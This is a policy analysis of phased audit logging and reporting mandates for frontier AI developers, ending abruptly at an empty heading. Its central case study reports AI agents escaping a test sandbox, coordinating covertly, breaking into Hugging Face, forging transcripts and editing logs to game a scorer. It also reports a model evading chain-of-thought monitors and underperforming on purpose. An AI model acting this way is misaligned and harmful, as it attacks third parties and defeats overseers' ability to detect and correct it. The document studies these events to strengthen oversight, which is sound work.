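# Designing phased audit logging and reporting duties for frontier AI developers

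## The duties and the laws that impose them

A logging and reporting mandate for frontier AI requires developers of the most capable models to keep specified records, report to a regulator at set times and open the records to checking. A phased mandate introduces these duties in stages. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed laws that contain some of these duties. Members of the US Congress have proposed several federal versions, but none had become law by early December 2026.

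Most of these laws cover developers based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, developers pass large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, a little each time. Under the US state laws, a general-purpose model becomes a frontier model once its training exceeds 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need to run continuously for nearly four months to reach that threshold. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it also meets a size threshold, such as a level of annual revenue, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

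### Record, retain, report, check, penalise

Engineers at Alder, a hypothetical large frontier developer, let AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) run overnight on the company's own systems. At 02:14 one Tuesday, an agent connects to a server outside the company.

Alder has to record that connection before anyone can apply the law to it. An audit log is a time-ordered record of who or what took each action and on which system. A useful entry would give the time, the agent, the account the agent was using, the outside address and the data sent in each direction. Alder then has to keep the entry, because people may have no reason to look for it until months later. A law can set a retention period during which no one may delete it.

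A report differs from a log because Alder's staff write it after the events and choose what to include. They write one for the regulator either on a fixed schedule or when something has gone wrong. A two-page report may cover three months of agent activity. Suppose it states that no agent reached an outside network. In an audit, an outside firm would pick some nights at random and check that statement against the logs for those nights. If the statement is false, or the log for one of the nights is missing, a regulator or an attorney general can seek a penalty.

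A weak step makes the later ones less effective. If Alder deletes its agent logs after thirty days, an auditor who arrives in the spring can read the report and interview the people who wrote it, but can't check the logs for what happened at 02:14 on that Tuesday. A government lawyer who suspects a false statement has little evidence to prove it.

### Why governments want the evidence

The argument for imposing these duties starts from the fact that AI companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. On the report's account, California's SB 53 eases the dilemma because it relies on companies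 to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Legislators can then use the resulting information when they write later laws. The approach goes back to the earlier California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

In its findings, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) declares an intent "to create more transparency" and acknowledges that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a far more interventionist proposal, also seeks data. It would set up a federal testing programme, partly to give Congress empirical results on which to base legislation.

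The Carnegie team is close to its subject. One co-author has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. These ties do not make the reasoning wrong, and Ziosi and her co-authors acknowledge that verification needs work. They write that California still has to strengthen its ecosystem for evaluation and assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, objects to trusting the companies. "No industry gets to police itself", she said in November 2026, complaining that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Yet her own proposal also relies on safety frameworks and incident reports, with stronger government oversight added, and under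 either approach officials need something to compare a claim with in order to verify it.

### Which laws are in force

Of the three state laws, only California's is already binding. The governor approved the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The EU's AI Act applies from a lower level of training compute, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has declined to sign and must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act.

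The fullest text in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Rep. Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Don Beyer have published an outline of a SAFE AI Act (Rep. Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley's testing bill has been in committee since September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).

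| Regime | What it is | Who administers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State law on published frameworks, model reports, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | California Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law close to SB 53, with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports | Department of Financial Services | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
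| Illinois SB 315 | State law close to SB 53, with a yearly outside audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | EU law on risk assessment, security and incident reporting, with a voluntary code on how to comply | European AI Office | In force; duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
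| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill on frameworks, reports, audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Not law; in House committees, with a rewrite under way |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of a federal bill on frameworks, incident reports, penalties and emergency powers | Federal government | Not law; bill text still to come |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft on testing, safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluators | Department of Commerce | Not law; shared with members of Congress |
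| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Federal bill for mandatory testing of the most powerful models | Department of Energy | Not law; in the Senate Commerce Committee |

### Reports without a prescribed log

The American texts contain plenty about reports but very little about logs like Alder's. The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example, because sections 2 to 7 contain all its reporting, audit and verification duties. A large frontier developer would have to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, meaning documented procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It would have to commission an outside audit each year of whether it had followed the framework. Every three months, it would normally have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Any frontier developer, large or not, would have to report a critical safety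 incident within 72 hours.

Three clauses in those sections oblige somebody to keep something:

- A large developer keeps the unredacted audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.
- A developer that blacks out part of a publication keeps the hidden information for at least five years.
- The very largest developers and their licensed verifiers keep each assessment report for at least five years, along with the "materials supporting the report".

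The third comes closest to a duty to preserve logs, since a verifier might have relied on some. But it applies only to the top tier of companies, and only to material used in an assessment. No clause in sections 2 to 7 requires a developer to create an operational log. The clauses also don't list agent actions, access to model weights or changes to safeguards as events to record, or set how long to keep such records.

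The bill gives auditors a broad right of access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information they reasonably need. That right works well where records exist, but auditors cannot inspect a log that the company never made or has already deleted in the ordinary course of business.

The incident duty also lacks a logging requirement, and here the omission could do harm. The 72-hour reporting period in the US House of Representatives bill starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer with sparse logs is less likely to learn such facts, so it would have less to report than a more careful competitor and could look safer as a result.

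The state laws follow the same pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares them with the June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, sorts their main obligations into frameworks, model reports, channels for reporting risks and incidents, and whistleblower protection. New York and Illinois also require filings on ownership and business information, and Illinois requires an audit. The list does not include operational logs. Illinois's long retention period, deployment plus five years, applies to the audit report. The federal bill and the state laws therefore prescribe documents about a developer's conduct but leave the record of the conduct itself largely to the developer. This conclusion is firmer for the federal bill, where it rests on the wording of each clause, than for the state laws, where it rests on a list of their main duties. New York's law also provides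 for rulemaking, which might add to those duties.

A developer can still take on a logging duty through its own published framework, because the framework binds it and the state laws penalize breaches. If Alder's framework promises to log every agent's network connections, Alder must do so on the terms it wrote, while a rival that makes no such promise has no logging duty. The FRONTIER Act would also direct the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must cover topics including the security of model weights, incident response and internal governance. An Under Secretary who wanted to require logging could probably include it in those minimums, though the bill does not require it.

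Europe's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring logs. Signatories must track and document serious incidents, reconstruct the chain of events and the root cause, and keep the documentation for at least five years. Reconstructing a chain of events requires some log of it, but the duty to document applies only after someone has noticed an incident.

### The federal bills and the fate of state law

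Whether a state could close the gap by itself depends on whether federal law preempts, or overrides, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund and directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models specifically.

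Their July bill narrowed this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Laws on deployment, protecting minors and a state's own purchases would survive. The summary names the existing state laws SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, despite the word "new".

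The change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the June draft, according to Rep. Trahan's office. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but asked Congress to leave state laws alone until their federal replacements are ready. The federal framework and audit duties would begin only a year after enactment, so if the state laws stopped applying at enactment, developers would not owe anyone a framework during that year.

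Under the July clause, a state that required operational logs would risk a ruling that it had imposed a new obligation on transparency or auditing. The federal bill would not impose a logging duty of its own, so the lack of one would extend nationwide.

On 19 November, Trahan released a new outline that turns the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, so a state could add a logging duty to the federal minimum. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also widen incident reporting and impose disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human work. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and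 Trahan may go ahead without him.

The SAFE AI outline, released the same day, takes the same position. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, Baker Botts reports. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. Only the department could seek to stop a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a further outline, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. The outline calls for risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, and for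 independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". These evaluators could read existing logs without waiting for a report, but the developer would still decide what to log unless the law specified it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright.

None of this is close to enactment. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, and the last action it records is referral to committee on 23 July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

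Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, by the count of Lau and colleagues. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so a bill needs at least four Republicans. Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the 60 votes are probably within reach and sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract a supermajority. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave both the scope and the timing of any law uncertain. Reporting duties look likelier to pass than anything stronger, and no federal frontier AI statute currently prevents a state legislature from prescribing logs.

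## Decide what the logs must be able to prove

Drafters of a logging law do better to start with the questions a regulator will ask, after an accident or during a routine check, and then require the records needed to answer them. Requiring everything a developer's computers can record would produce an enormous archive that might still lack the entry the regulator needed.

| The regulator's question | Record that answers it | What someone should be able to establish from it |
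|---|---|---|
| Was the model covered by the law? | Compute ledger | How many operations went into training the model and any earlier model it grew out of, and when the total passed the threshold |
| Was it tested before use, and with what result? | Evaluation results | Which version the developer tested, when, with which safeguards on, and every score, including the bad ones |
| Who approved its use? | Approval record | A named person, the date, the evidence that person had and any conditions they set |
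| What did it do? | Agent transcript, backed by logs from the systems the agent touched | Each instruction, command and result, in order |
| Who could reach its weights? | Weight-access log | Which people and programs had permission, and which of them used it |
| When did the company know? | Alert and triage history | When each warning appeared, who looked at it, what they concluded and what they did |
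| Did it do what it later reported? | The report, set beside the other six records | Whether the dates, counts and promised actions match |

An agent transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including its tool calls (the commands it issues to other programs). Triage means sorting alerts into those that need action and those that don't.

The compute ledger has to link a model to its predecessors. Suppose Alder trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later trains it further with another 3 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26, though neither run does alone. If the law counts the total, a regulator needs a ledger that connects the two runs to see that Alder owes any duties.

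### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report that August. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

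Many of the exercises may have been impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another were among these. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they turned an internal service for downloading software into a shared message board. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI would have had trouble answering several of the seven questions if a regulator had asked them. On coverage, OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol", which doesn't give the number of operations used to train it. Keeping track of versions was difficult too. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that they had since found.

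The question about testing before use needs careful wording, because in this case the test was itself a use of the model. A law that required test results only before a public release would not have covered a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The evaluation record should therefore also cover the conditions of the test, such as which networks the agents could reach. OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September, describes an alignment evaluation that must be completed before the model can be used internally. This kind of evaluation checks whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. If the results and the approval were dated, a regulator could check that the evaluation came first.

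OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster and obtained access tokens for the service that stores the company's secrets. A weight-access log would have to list programs and agents as well as employees to help a regulator find out whether that control ever extended to stored weights.

### What the outside investigators had

The independent account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

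OpenAI gave the investigators two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board. It had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, search for particular behaviours and pick out passages for a human to check. The investigators also matched messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them. To test how complete their records were, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced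 each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that they held records of a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps.

About 1,200 agents took part in the message board, by METR's count, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The transcripts gave only start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing available, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A regulator trying to establish whether an agent acted before or after an alert would want more reliable times than these estimates.

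Using AI to read the records introduced its own errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and METR writes that it cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis. Regulators who receive records on this scale will probably also have to depend on AI analysis that may be unreliable, at least until they can use a model they have more reason to trust.

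### Motive and the limits of the inquiry

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any answer not reached by the intended method, so they looked for a way to fool it. In fact, OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers for full marks.

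The evidence for this motive is suggestive. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the analysis agents classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. OpenAI instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems whichever motive was stronger, but the motive affects the remedy. A company that blames theft of answers will guard the answers, while one that blames fear of the scorer has more reason to remove impossible tasks.

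OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and covered seven agreed questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, and it allowed them only thirty verbatim snippets of chain of thought. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting choices.

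The choice of records mattered as much as the number. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not what share of the agents on the board did so. The investigators didn't get a set of 1,196 transcripts until the third visit. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board.

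They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the compromised software service with a fresh copy. OpenAI told METR that the switch erased the messages on the earlier board, but writes in its own report that it preserved the old service's storage. Both statements could be true if the new service started empty and the old disks survived. A regulator would want to know whether the earlier messages still exist, because they bear on what the company could have learned before the attack.

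### What OpenAI knew, and when

The alert and triage history is the most instructive record in this case. The dates below come from the two August reports.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
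| 5 July | After an outage and a further alert, responders found that the service was under an intruder's administrator-level control, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI approved a restart of the evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems |
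| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face incident and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI did not know on 17 July that it was writing to the victim of its own agents. Drawing on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

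The date on which OpenAI "knew" depends on which fact it had to know. On 27 June, responders already knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, but the attack on Hugging Face had not begun. OpenAI made the connection 23 days later. It says the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time, but acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

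To settle such a dispute, the history has to show when software raised an alert, when a person read it, and when someone with authority to stop the run heard about it. It also has to preserve the reasons for decisions to do nothing. In this case, it should show why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue, and whether the person who approved the restart on 7 July had read what they found. A regulator could then tell a reasonable mistake from a warning that never reached the right person. Which of these three times should start a legal deadline depends on how the law defines a reportable incident.

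The same history can be used to check whether a developer meets its own targets. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the teams then cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. A regulator could compare the timestamps for fifty alerts to see how often the company met these targets.

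### Chain of thought as evidence

Some of what the investigators learned would not appear in any network log. Before the attack ended, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which is good evidence that it recognised the limits of its task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human to misbehaviour, and METR reports that none of them did. OpenAI also reviewed the chains of thought from earlier training and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased during one of the runs that produced the research model. Someone reading them at the time might have caught the behaviour as it developed.

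But a model can leave things out of its chain of thought. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The trade outlet Forkast reports that when a prompt tells Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that reads only its chain of thought catches less than 11% of the cases it should, down from nearly 100%.

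These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide things, and they don't show that it does so in ordinary work. OpenAI says in Astra's system card, its published safety documentation, that it found no sign of steganography, meaning reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. Its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in one evaluation from the card, which Gizmodo quotes, simply telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. That should worry anyone drafting a logging law, because a legal duty to keep and inspect chains of thought would be public knowledge, and a model might learn of it.

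Later models may produce even less reasoning that people can read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to the architecture OpenAI used in Astra, which passes information repeatedly through the same internal layers. They mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until humans could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all. A law requiring developers to keep "the model's reasoning" could then leave records that no one could interpret.

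Chains of thought still belong in the record. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring them "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Investigators should take an admission in a chain of thought seriously, but they learn much less from the absence of one, and less with Astra than with its predecessor.

### Why action records must stand on their own

A regulator should be able to establish what an agent did without relying on the agent's explanation. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations this way, by matching separate records of the same events. Responders at OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and that the address of OpenAI's software service had appeared in its investigation.

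Transcripts alone are weaker evidence, because some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Every case it found was a small, obvious test, though it could not exclude subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements can be true only if OpenAI was describing other attempts, or if its graders and monitors read logs other than the transcripts it handed over. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask which explanation was correct.

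The remedy is to record an agent's actions using a system the agent doesn't control. Agents in the incident often edited the log files they could reach in their own workspaces, but this didn't affect the transcripts that investigators read, because a separate mechanism had produced them. Logs from the network, the software service and the cloud provider would each provide another record of the same action. Proving that nobody altered the logs afterwards is a separate problem. The logs must also identify the agent. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the software service, so a regulator could not tell from an entry under that credential alone which workload had acted.

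Action records can be hard to interpret on their own. A connection to Hugging Face might be an ordinary download or part of a break-in, and the chain of thought may be the quickest way to tell which. It makes sense to require both, and to use the chain of thought to explain the action record but never to replace it.

### What it takes to show that a safeguard worked

One reliable entry can prove that something happened, but to prove that a safeguard works, a developer has to show how often it faced a real threat and what happened each time. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. An auditor who saw only the entry for the blocked attempt would count it as a success for the controls.

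The 27 June alert was a different sort of failure because the run continued even after the monitoring tool detected something real and responders traced it to its source. That is why Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". A developer could truthfully report that its monitoring raised an alert in June, but a regulator who read only that would be misled. Smaller cases of misbehaviour also belong in the record, even when no harm follows. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log these cases systematically and have the most serious investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers.

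OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running at the time. Earlier monitoring had focused more on staff use of coding agents than on research workloads. The claim is plausible, since many of these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after studying the case closely, and the outside investigators had no remit to test it. To check it, a regulator would need the saved transcripts and the exact version of the monitor. It would also need to know how many harmless runs that version would have flagged, because a monitor that flagged every run would have caught this one too.

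A record with no alerts is the hardest to judge. Suppose Alder reports no alerts for a quarter in which three of its agents misbehaved, each in one run. If Alder's monitor watches half of all runs and catches 80% of the misbehaviour in those, each bad run has a 40% chance of raising an alert. The chance that all three go unnoticed is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If the monitor catches only 11%, the upper limit of Forkast's figure for Astra under instructions to evade, that chance rises to about 84%. Both figures assume the three runs are independent. If the agents share a trick that the monitor can't recognise, a quarter with no alerts is even more likely.

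The regulator can therefore learn little from a quarter without alerts unless it also knows how many runs the monitor covered, whether it was working throughout and how much misbehaviour it catches. Alder could measure the last of these by planting staged misbehaviour among its ordinary runs and recording how much the monitor caught. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work as intended. If Alder planted forty staged cases in the quarter and its monitor caught thirty-eight, an otherwise empty alert log would be fair evidence that misbehaviour of the kinds staged was rare in the runs the monitor covered. Without any staged cases, the regulator couldn't tell whether the log was empty because there was little misbehaviour to catch or because the monitor was broken.

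## Set the coverage thresholds

A developer must keep such records only if the law covers it, and every law so far decides coverage with numerical thresholds. Drafters can base coverage on the computing used to develop a model, the developer's revenue or AI spending, or the model's capabilities. Thresholds for computing or money are easy to write into a statute but only roughly indicate danger. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but no one knows whether the law applies until the model has been built and properly tested.

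The three US state laws use the same two thresholds. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on frontier developers whose gross revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same tests, as does the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety Measures Act*.

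Coverage under New York's original bill also required a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 10^26 figure is older than any of these laws, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023.

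The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above that, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems shut down. It bases its coverage threshold on the cost of computing instead of the number of operations. Anthropic (2026) proposed its own coverage tests in its Advanced AI Framework in June. Baker Botts says the company's later draft bill puts the framework's ideas into legal form, but Baker Botts takes its threshold figures from the framework, so those in the draft bill may differ.

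| Regime | Compute test | Money test | Who can change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Over 10^26 operations | For heavier duties, over $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year | The legislature, which receives a yearly official report |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The Under Secretary, who can only raise them |
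| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth over $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from the system in the preceding calendar year | The Secretary of Homeland Security, every year |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 operations | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Left open; an agency would review the criteria yearly |

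### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a parameter is active if it is used to process a given token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights on each token. Running the model forwards takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights during training takes about four more.

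The 8 × 10^25 operations in Alder's first training run could come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining a model with 400 billion active parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens takes about that many operations (6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^13)). The further 3 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, could come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

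All three state laws count the total, because they add "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original run. The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act also names reinforcement learning. Alder would have passed the EU threshold an eighth of the way through pretraining.

The formula fits reinforcement learning less well because the model has to generate its attempts before it can train on any of them. Generation takes two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes six. If Alder trains on half of what the model generates, generation accounts for two-fifths of the 3 × 10^25 operations. Excluding generation would bring the total down to 9.8 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Computing "for" reinforcement learning probably includes generation, but neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act includes it expressly.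 A drafter could resolve this by adding a short clause.

Some of the texts also leave it unclear when Alder becomes a frontier developer. California and New York cover a developer that has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing, so Alder would qualify on the first day of pretraining if it had already planned the later stage. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer that has initiated the training of a frontier model, but omits the words about intention. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also omits them in the version before final passage. Under those two texts, Alder could argue that it had no frontier model until the total passed 10^26, perhaps months into the work. A logging law should follow California, because Alder could not create logs for those months afterward.

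Even a precise count of operations is only a rough measure of capability. Better data and methods produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. Letting a model reason for longer in use can improve its results without adding to the training total. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. If Alder spent 3 × 10^25 operations on the small model, the state definitions would probably count only those operations, since the small model isn't a modification of the large one. A recital of the EU AI Act, by contrast, includes synthetic data generation in the total.

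### Who can check the count

Anyone can do this calculation when a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish either, and public estimates are lacking for the closed models of 2026.

The state laws do little about this. SB 53 requires a developer that releases a frontier model to publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and several other items, but not its training compute. Anthropic's framework would bar outside evaluators from disclosing a model's size or cost, which is commercially reasonable because such figures could help competitors work out how the model was made.

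A confidential filing would avoid the problem. New York already requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement at least every two years, and its AI office, which can decide what the statement must contain, could ask for compute totals. The filing would still miss developers with low revenue and those that wrongly believed they were under the threshold. A drafter could instead require a compute total from every developer whose planned training compute exceeds half the threshold.

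### Revenue and spending

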